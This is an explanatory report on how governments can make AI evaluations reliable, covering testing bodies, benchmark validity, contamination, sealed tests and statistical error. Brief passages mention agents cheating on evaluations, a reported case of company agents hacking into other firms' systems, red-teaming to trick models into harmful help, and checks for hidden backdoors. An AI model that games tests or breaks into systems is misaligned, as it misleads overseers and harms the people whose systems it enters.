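# What makes an AI evaluation reliable enough for government use

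## What do governments want AI evaluations for?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. In the simplest kind, a computer marks a model's answers to a fixed list of questions. In more elaborate ones, a tester gives the model access to a simulated computer network and records whether it breaks in, or gives two groups of people the same task and lets only one group use the model. Companies run evaluations to improve and advertise their products, while governments run them because they must make decisions about AI systems and have little other evidence. Even the engineers who build a model often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, so nobody can predict its behaviour from its design.

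Governments tested AI long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards, began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. NIST's 2021 paper *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then. A fingerprint matcher does one job, and a tester knows beforehand what a correct match is, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes on almost any job a user can describe. The same paper, written before general-purpose chatbots reached the public, says NIST's staff did not believe a single meaningful test for all of AI was possible.

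### Who does the testing

The main US tester of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it inside NIST. CAISI took its current name in autumn 2026, after President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in September, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST lists the unit's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessing foreign models. They also include an unusual duty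 for a testing body, guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It works with classified information, which includes much of the knowledge about real attackers.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built up its testing team since November 2023. It described its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers' cooperation.

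The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom has coordinated it since December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

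### The decisions a test serves

INESIA, the French evaluation institute in the International Network, has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access. Its first recommendation, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is to settle which decision the evaluation will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. Government decisions about AI fall into roughly four groups, and a test that works well for one group can be nearly useless for another.

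The first use is to warn of national security dangers, for which an evaluator wants to know the most that a model could do for a hostile and competent user. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that a developer adds to keep users from getting harmful help. A model that refuses to write attack software may still be able to write it, and a user who gets around the refusal can use that ability. So the evaluator switches the safeguards off and allows many attempts. Even a rare success matters a lot, because an attacker can try many times too. The result may reach a threshold, a level of measured capability at which a government or developer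 has said it will act.

An agency buying an assistant to answer questions about benefits, by contrast, needs to know how the product usually performs, with its safeguards on, for the staff and members of the public who will use it. If the product gives an excellent answer only once in ten tries, the agency has a reason not to buy it. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, evaluate tools on USAi, a platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promised to develop methods for measuring performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows".

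How much error a buyer can accept depends on the use. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, says in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that a clinical application leaves less room for mistakes than a customer service chatbot. The choice of score can also depend on the buyer's aims. Two agencies could buy the same tool for sorting job applications, and one might care most about how many strong candidates it misses (measured by recall), while the other cares most about how many weak candidates it lets through (measured by precision).

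A regulator enforcing a law also needs results that hold up in a dispute, so a quick secret test that can be good enough to warn a minister would be a poor basis for a fine. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls below a legal risk threshold, but the regulator's own test puts the model above it. Unless each side can repeat the other's test and get the same answer, they can't settle the dispute. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, therefore requires evaluations to demonstrate three properties. The International Network's July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, lists them as internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

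Fairness between models is especially important when governments compare domestic models with foreign ones. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators always score the outputs of different models by the same criteria, but it is less strict about how evaluators obtain those outputs. Identical prompts can make a gap between models look larger or smaller than it is, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Tailoring the prompts to each model, however, makes the result depend partly on the evaluator's skill. The US government also wants to compare more than capability. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) outlined CAISI's work on Chinese models,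 which includes a report on how far DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, something coding and mathematics tests would not detect.

### Models, systems and agents

Before choosing a test, an evaluator has to say what the object of the test is, and the word "AI" covers at least three.

A model is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces an output. A system is the application a developer builds around a model, including instructions the user never sees, a store of documents, filters, an interface and links to other software. People use systems, but Singapore AISI observes in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a large share of evaluation research has gone into models. This gap matters most to buyers. Even with a good model, an agency's assistant can fail because it retrieved last year's rules from the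 document store, and the AI Verify Foundation found that connecting a model to existing data and processes adds points of failure.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. This repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. The scaffold affects what the agent can achieve, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

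A test of a model usually checks whether an output is correct. For agents, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints, and treats variation between runs as information rather than noise. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a task that needs 20 correct steps in only about 36 per cent of runs (0.95^20), if errors are independent and it never repairs one. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this figure is too low, but the calculation shows why one impressive answer or successful run is weak evidence about long tasks.

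### The main kinds of evaluation

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Some items are multiple-choice, while others ask for free text, which a second language model often grades against written criteria. Writing good items takes expert labour, but evaluators can then test each new model in the same way for little more than the price of the computing. This makes benchmarks useful for ranking models and for screening, where evaluators use a model's score to decide whether to look further.

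The International Network's guide warns that automating tests pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. Organisations that test finished applications seem to find general benchmarks of limited use. In a Singapore pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check content safety in public-facing applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). They most often built test data for the particular use.

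Agent tasks cost more to set up and run than questionnaires. The evaluator has to build an environment, supply tools, and write a check on whether the agent reached the goal. For cyber tests, the environment may be a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can do no harm. One run can involve hundreds of steps, and the evaluator needs many runs because they differ. Unlike questionnaires, agent tasks can show whether a model can combine actions to reach a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program and then using it to break in. But agents can cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI has published research on. The evaluator also has to seal the environment properly. In 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

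In an adversarial test of safeguards, or red-teaming, testers try to persuade or trick the system into giving harmful help. Testers can automate some of this, such as checking whether a model refuses a long list of forbidden requests, but finding new tricks takes skilled people and time. CAISI also tests the security of agents by attacking frontier models with novel methods. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove there are none, since testers with other methods or more time might find one. A government also needs to read these results together with those of capability tests done without safeguards, because weak safeguards matter less on a model that can do little harm.

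Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps people complete a task. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the AI system and one with the tools people would have had anyway, such as internet search, and compare how many succeed. If 40 of 100 people succeed with the model and 30 of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model can do very well on a written exam and give almost no uplift, because users could already find the same facts or because the hard part of the task is manual work. It can also give a lot of uplift to people who would not have known what to search for. Uplift is close to what a government wants to know about misuse, but the studies are expensive and slow. Researchers must recruit and supervise participants and find a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and a newer model may be out before the results are.

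Trials in real settings come closest to actual use. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) gets access to whole applications from their developers and tests how well they work under varied conditions. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how the programme combines expert annotations with feedback from human testers. Other trials follow a system after an agency has started using it. Only these can catch unusual requests, outdated databases or employees who stop checking the system's work. However, they take up real users' time, and their results often apply to only one workplace. They also happen too late to warn of a dangerous model before its release.

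Two further kinds overlap with these. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as repeating a party line, regardless of its capabilities. In expert assessments, specialists judge whether a model's work reaches a professional standard. The International Network recommends using several kinds in layers. In an August 2026 draft, NIST offered organisations a framework called "TEVV-Athlon" for assembling their own mix. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

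### How evaluation became a stated priority

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which recommends policies for federal agencies and covers evaluation in two of its three parts. The part on innovation has a section headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", which says rigorous evaluations could be "a critical tool" for measuring how well and how reliably AI works in regulated industries. It also recommends that regulators eventually "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing laws to AI. The section calls for guidelines from NIST and CAISI so that agencies can run their own tests, support for the science of measurement, meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers, and secure testbeds for trying out systems in fields such as farming, transport and health care.

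The other passage, in the part on diplomacy and security, recommends that CAISI lead the work to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan's reasoning is that American companies are ahead, so the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". CAISI is also to examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence. The work with frontier developers depends on their cooperation, because a recommendation to agencies doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a model. Neither passage sets a standard for how good an evaluation has to be before an agency acts on it.

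The change shows internationally in the institutions' names. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name that June. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network took its present name and committed to the science of measurement and evaluation. The National (2026) reported that NIST's consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name at the end of May 2026, with a new focus on innovation and adoption and six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

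The stated purpose of government evaluations has changed more than the tests have. The International Network's founding statement opened with safety, while its guide opens with trust and "confident adoption". But CAISI still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

The Network's first guide covers automated evaluations of models. It leaves out safeguard testing, propensity, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. The NIST draft it builds on, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is also about automated benchmarks. Starting there is sensible, since new evaluators will probably run such tests first. But official guidance is therefore furthest along for the cheapest kind of test, while warnings about weapons and decisions about purchases depend heavily on other kinds. Even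 for benchmarks, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

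## Does the test measure what it is said to measure?

An evaluation usually reaches a minister as a single sentence, such as "AI agents can now do the routine work of a software engineer". To reach that sentence, the tester makes three inferences: from the model's performance on test items to a score, from the score to an ability (which testing specialists call the construct), and from the ability to a claim about the world that somebody could act on.

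Suppose a department wants to know whether an AI agent could repair faults in the software that pays its pensions. The best agents repair about 400 of the 500 real software faults in one benchmark. To get from items to score, the tester assumes that the marking is right, but an automatic check may reject a good repair because it doesn't use a particular name, or accept a bad one because the check doesn't cover the case that fails. To get from score to construct, here skill at software repair, the tester assumes that the 500 faults are a fair sample and that the agent repaired them by skill, but the faults may all come from one kind of program, or the agent may have already seen the solutions.

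Even if the agent is good at repairing software, the claim about pensions may not follow. The department's programs may be forty years old and written in a language the benchmark leaves out. A wrong repair could also stop somebody's income. The department would also need to know how often its own programmers get such repairs right, and Keller and colleagues note that many evaluations lack such a human baseline.

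Strength in one part of an evaluation doesn't make up for a failure in another. For example, adding more items to a test makes the score more consistent, but it doesn't make the test valid if the items measure the wrong thing.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a reference, but no reference exists for "reasoning" or "fairness", so the evidence that a test measures them has to be indirect.

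Some of this evidence comes from comparing tests with one another. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity). They should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else, such as reasoning (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, and compared the rankings.

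BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, turned out to have a misleading name. Its items describe two people from different social groups and ask a question about them, and the score called BBQ-accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. To see whether the label "bias" fits, Desai and colleagues calculated

D = mean |ρ(BBQ, reasoning benchmarks)| − mean |ρ(BBQ, other bias benchmarks)|

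where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The vertical bars remove the minus signs, so that only the strength of the relationship counts. With invented averages of 0.7 for reasoning and 0.3 for bias, D would be 0.4. A positive D means that the benchmark behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test, and this is what they found for BBQ-accuracy. A likely reason is that many of the items contain the fact that answers the question, so a model that reads carefully does well whatever its prejudices.

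BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. An agency that uses it to choose the fairer of two products may instead choose the one with better reading comprehension.

The rest of the study gives governments reason to be cautious about other labels too. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, so a good result on one may be weak evidence of how a model would do on another. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks, for instance, correlated with benchmarks of other abilities about as well as with one another, so scores with different labels may measure much the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept. But correlations alone can't show what a test measures. Two bias benchmarks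 may rank models differently because one of them is bad, or because they define bias differently and both measure it well.

### What official guidance asks of evaluators

Two official documents advise evaluators on how to choose a valid test, and following either is voluntary. The first is a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), published on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also asked for comments from people who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. The second is the International Network's guide, which in July 2026 still cited NIST's draft rather than a final version. The two make much the same points about validity, and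 the Network's shorter account fits the pension example well.

The evaluator states the evaluation's purpose before developing or running anything, and includes it in the report. Here the purpose might be to decide whether an agent may propose repairs for a programmer to check. Deciding whether the agent may change live software on its own would need a harder test.

The evaluator should then define the construct precisely enough to test and list what the definition leaves out. "Software engineering" is too vague. A tester can check "repairing reported faults in existing Python code without breaking anything else", and readers can see that the result doesn't cover older languages or the design of new systems. If the construct has parts, such as finding the fault and then repairing it, the evaluator should measure them separately or at least keep one from distorting the result for the other.

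The evaluator then has to explain why the tasks and their scoring represent the construct. The International Network distinguishes between benchmarks that measure a construct directly, those that are only related to it, and those that predict a later outcome. For a benchmark that is only related, it asks for further evidence from use cases, subject experts and threat models (descriptions of who might do harm and how).

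The Network also wants evaluators to read the test items where they can, checking their subject matter, difficulty, format and marking. This step is easy to skip because popular testing software, such as Inspect and Moonshot, comes with many benchmarks installed, so an evaluator can run one without reading its items.

A test that is too easy or too hard can't be used to tell models apart. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. If three agents score 97, 98 and 98 per cent, the department learns little about which to choose. Human results also help in interpreting a score. A score of 10 per cent would be impressive if experts manage 5 per cent, but poor if beginners manage 60.

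*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a similar order for whole AI systems. An organisation starts from its own objectives and works down to the events and tools that will supply data on each concept it wants to measure. NIST took comments on the framework until 6 October.

An evaluator can follow all this advice and still produce a weak test, because the Network sets no minimum standard for the definition or the justification. But a reader who has the definition, the justification and the exclusions in writing can at least see where the test is weak.

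### A review of 445 benchmarks

Published benchmarks often fall short of these standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

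Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

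Test creators often chose items for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of cases, they took all the items from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0 per cent they took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

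Bean and colleagues also worked through one popular benchmark, GSM8K, in full. It is a set of word problems in school mathematics, and they judged it generally valid as a measure of how well a model solves such problems. But its creators offered it as a way of probing "informal reasoning", and the problems can't support a claim about logical reasoning in general. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was missing. The creators gave their own model a calculator for the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would have made the calculator part of the benchmark, because otherwise two testers with different set-ups can get different scores from the same model.

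The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it doesn't measure the quality of CAISI's or UK AISI's unpublished tests. Still, it covers the kind of public benchmark that the International Network suggests surveying first. The Network seems to have taken the review seriously, because several of its instructions on defining constructs and justifying tasks match the checklist from Bean and colleagues almost word for word.

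### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

The pension example uses a real benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024. In each of its 500 problems, a model receives a description of a fault in an open-source Python project and the code from before the fault was repaired. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests. To pass, the repaired program must pass both the tests for that fault and the tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

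"Verified" refers to an earlier review in which OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Three engineers checked each problem independently. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One of these tests requires a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a model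 can repair the fault correctly and still fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. For one such problem, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. A further 5.1 per cent had other defects.

Of the 138 problems, 82 were flawed, which is 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 by skill, the highest score a model could reach by skill would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was less than three points below that limit, although there appeared to be 19 points left to gain. An agent that scored 80 per cent by solving 400 of the 418 sound problems would appear to fail one time in five, but it would have failed less than one time in twenty on problems with fair tests. A department would underrate such an agent, and so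 would a security agency that used the score to judge what a hostile user could do.

A higher score can even come from a worse agent. A model at 90 per cent, which is above the ceiling, must have passed at least 32 of the flawed problems. OpenAI describes these problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of those passes may be legitimate, but others would come from guessing a hidden requirement or already knowing it. Suppose one agent solves 400 sound problems and no flawed ones, while another solves 390 sound ones and passes 20 flawed ones. The second agent scores 82 per cent and the first scores 80, although the first is better at the job the department has in mind.

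The figure of 82 is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The o3 model solved those problems consistently, so their tests probably don't reject every reasonable repair. The tests could still accept bad repairs, and an audit of only the problems a model fails won't find that error.

The audit also gives an idea of how much work inspecting items can take. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, so checking little more than a quarter of one benchmark took at least 828 reviews. Few government evaluators could do this for every test, but they can start, as OpenAI did, with the items that strong models keep failing.

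### Contamination

OpenAI also found contamination, which is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, and the problems in SWE-bench come from public projects whose repairs anyone can read. Even if the marking is correct, a contaminated test doesn't reliably measure whether a model can work out an answer, because the model may have remembered it.

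OpenAI first noticed signs that GPT-5.2 had seen test material before when the model solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called edit_only, which the problem's description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting and roughly which version of the Django software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could reveal them, a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification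 number.

Faulty tests make contamination matter more. If a test requires a function name that the description doesn't give, a model working from the description fails, but a model that has read the original repair can pass. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to scores, so readers can't subtract its effect.

Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also point out that a popular benchmark can lose its value more slowly, as developers keep the techniques that raise the score and those techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular. When other researchers wrote new problems similar to GSM8K's, models did significantly worse on them.

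When a buyer tests a product, contamination makes the product look better than it is. In a test for dangerous knowledge, it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a government to restrict the model without good reason. Evaluators who suspect contamination might also dismiss a high score that correctly indicated danger.

One common precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters in the test files that developers can search for when they want to keep those files out of training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't help if the same material appears elsewhere without the string, as the repairs in SWE-bench do. Some researchers regularly write new test items or generate them with a program. The strictest precaution is never to release the test data.

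### NIST's sealed tests

NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the AITE road map (NIST, 2026), data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them all on that data in a closed environment, using the same metric. It then posts the scores of each named model, with their uncertainty, on a public leaderboard. Data providers learn how well leading models do their task, and model providers learn how their models compare with competitors'. Participation is voluntary, and according to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not secret.

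NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. The programme opened with three tests, all requiring a model to interpret images. The details below come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and *AITE Test Results*.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must decide | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Part of a diagram of electrical measurements | How probable it is that the image shows two dots, one dot or none | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels |
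| Human genome variant curation | An image of a small region of the genome and a description of variants in it | Whether all the variants are correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
| Public safety event recognition | Three frames from a video | Whether they show evidence of a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of false alarms and misses |

The quantum and genome tests are each meant to measure something narrow, and their items match it closely. The public safety test's items match its purpose a little less closely. NIST explains the test's value by the difficulty of watching many live image feeds at once, but the items consist of three still frames, and a model that does well on them may not cope with hours of video in which almost nothing happens. Sealing the data protects against contamination but doesn't close this gap. NIST describes the task as a basic ability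 and intends to add harder ones.

AITE is also still very small. It opened with results from a single example model, and it will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in its first phase. NIST hopes to eventually include hundreds of tasks. For now, it warns that users should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, so an agency can't yet use the leaderboard as a general buying guide.

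The NIST laboratory that manages AITE has tested face recognition software since 2000, using images that developers have not seen. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist in charge of those tests, called this "the gold standard" because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat". Brian Martin of the identity company IDEMIA told Route Fifty that face recognition would probably not have come as far without NIST's tests.

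Keeping a test sealed takes strict rules. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain that NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the images it processes or to contact any server. If NIST catches the software trying to contact one, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden images, so a developer who could submit every day might make small changes, keep the ones that raised the score, and gradually fit the software to those images.

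Some of this is harder with frontier models. NIST can run a face recognition program on its own computers, but many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' servers. A tester who sends sealed questions to those servers has to rely on an agreement that the company won't keep or study them. Developers can also train a model on questions of the same type, and the International Network warns that familiarity with a benchmark's format can by itself raise scores.

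### The price of secrecy

The drawback of sealed data is that outsiders can't inspect the items. Because the problems and tests in SWE-bench Verified were public, OpenAI could show that the benchmark was faulty, and anyone who doubts the audit can look up the missing function name. Even so, the audit came 18 months after the benchmark's release, though the whole industry was using the benchmark. If a sealed test had the same faults, only its owner and people the owner gave access to could find them, and a developer who believed its model had been failed wrongly would have little evidence to point to.

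The International Network advises evaluators to inspect test items and suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. An organisation that writes its own test can do both, but one that relies on somebody else's sealed test cannot inspect the items and has to trust their quality.

A test's owner can reduce the problem by publishing some items and holding back the rest, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Outsiders can then examine the public items, and if a model does much better on those than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason. The comparison only works if the owner drew both sets in the same way. For its face recognition tests, NIST pointed developers to public collections of similar pictures, including a set of police mugshots. For AITE, it publishes a test plan and a metric for each task. Outsiders can use this information to judge whether the type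 of item suits a particular decision, but they still have to trust NIST and its data providers to have the right answers.

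## How certain is the score?

Even a test with suitable questions and correct answers can give a different score when repeated. A model that scores 72 per cent on Monday may score 70 on Tuesday, and 66 on a different set of equally good questions. An official who compares a score with a threshold, or with a rival product's score, needs to know how large these differences can be.

Some of the variation in a score comes from the choice of items, since those in the test may be easier or harder than others the evaluator could have used. Some comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random and so can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The wording of the prompt also affects the score, as does the grader if a person or another model judges the answers. Evaluators can reduce the randomness in the answers by lowering a setting called temperature, but they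 can't remove it all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points even at a temperature of zero, because of unpredictable behaviour in the computing infrastructure.

### More items or more trials

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave evaluators a simple way to handle variation from items and answers. He imagines that the evaluator draws the test's questions at random from a very large set of possible questions, and wants to know how the model would do on the whole set. If the evaluator uses n items and runs K trials of each, then

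variance of the average score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Between-item variance is large when the model gets some questions right nearly always and others wrong nearly always, while within-item variance is large when its answers to the same question differ. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. With many questions, the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the model's true average.

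Extra trials shrink only the within-item part, while extra items shrink both. The table below applies the formula to a budget of 400 answers, using Miller's example of a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the items. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6.

| Items | Trials of each item | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval (percentage points) |
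|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 9.4 | ±18.3 |

An evaluator who asks ten questions 40 times each learns a lot about those ten questions but little about any others. In this example, even unlimited trials would remove only two-thirds of the variance in a score based on one trial per question. Extra trials are still worthwhile when new items are expensive, such as when each item is a simulated network. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Doing so can change the model's behaviour and can also turn within-item variance into between-item variance, which extra trials don't reduce.

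### Related items and paired comparisons

The formula assumes the items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. An agency might test its benefits assistant with 500 questions, 20 on each of 25 leaflets. If the assistant misreads a leaflet, it may get most of the 20 questions about it wrong, so the test provides less information than 500 independent questions would.

Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this:

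SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different items in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When related items tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

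Comparing two models calls for a different adjustment, and this one works in the evaluator's favour. If both models answer the same questions and the set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. The evaluator should therefore subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, and calculate the standard error of those differences. The variance of the difference is

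Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator compares two averages, the models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the result is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many trials as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

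Extra trials help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Pairing the models' results by item removes much of the variation between items, and most of what remains is chance variation in the answers. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests he examined, which covered more than 100,000 pairs of models. With a fixed budget, an evaluator measuring one model should usually add items, while one choosing between two models may gain more from adding trials. A buyer who has only the published averages can't make a paired comparison, which requires the item-by-item results or at least the correlation between the two models' scores.

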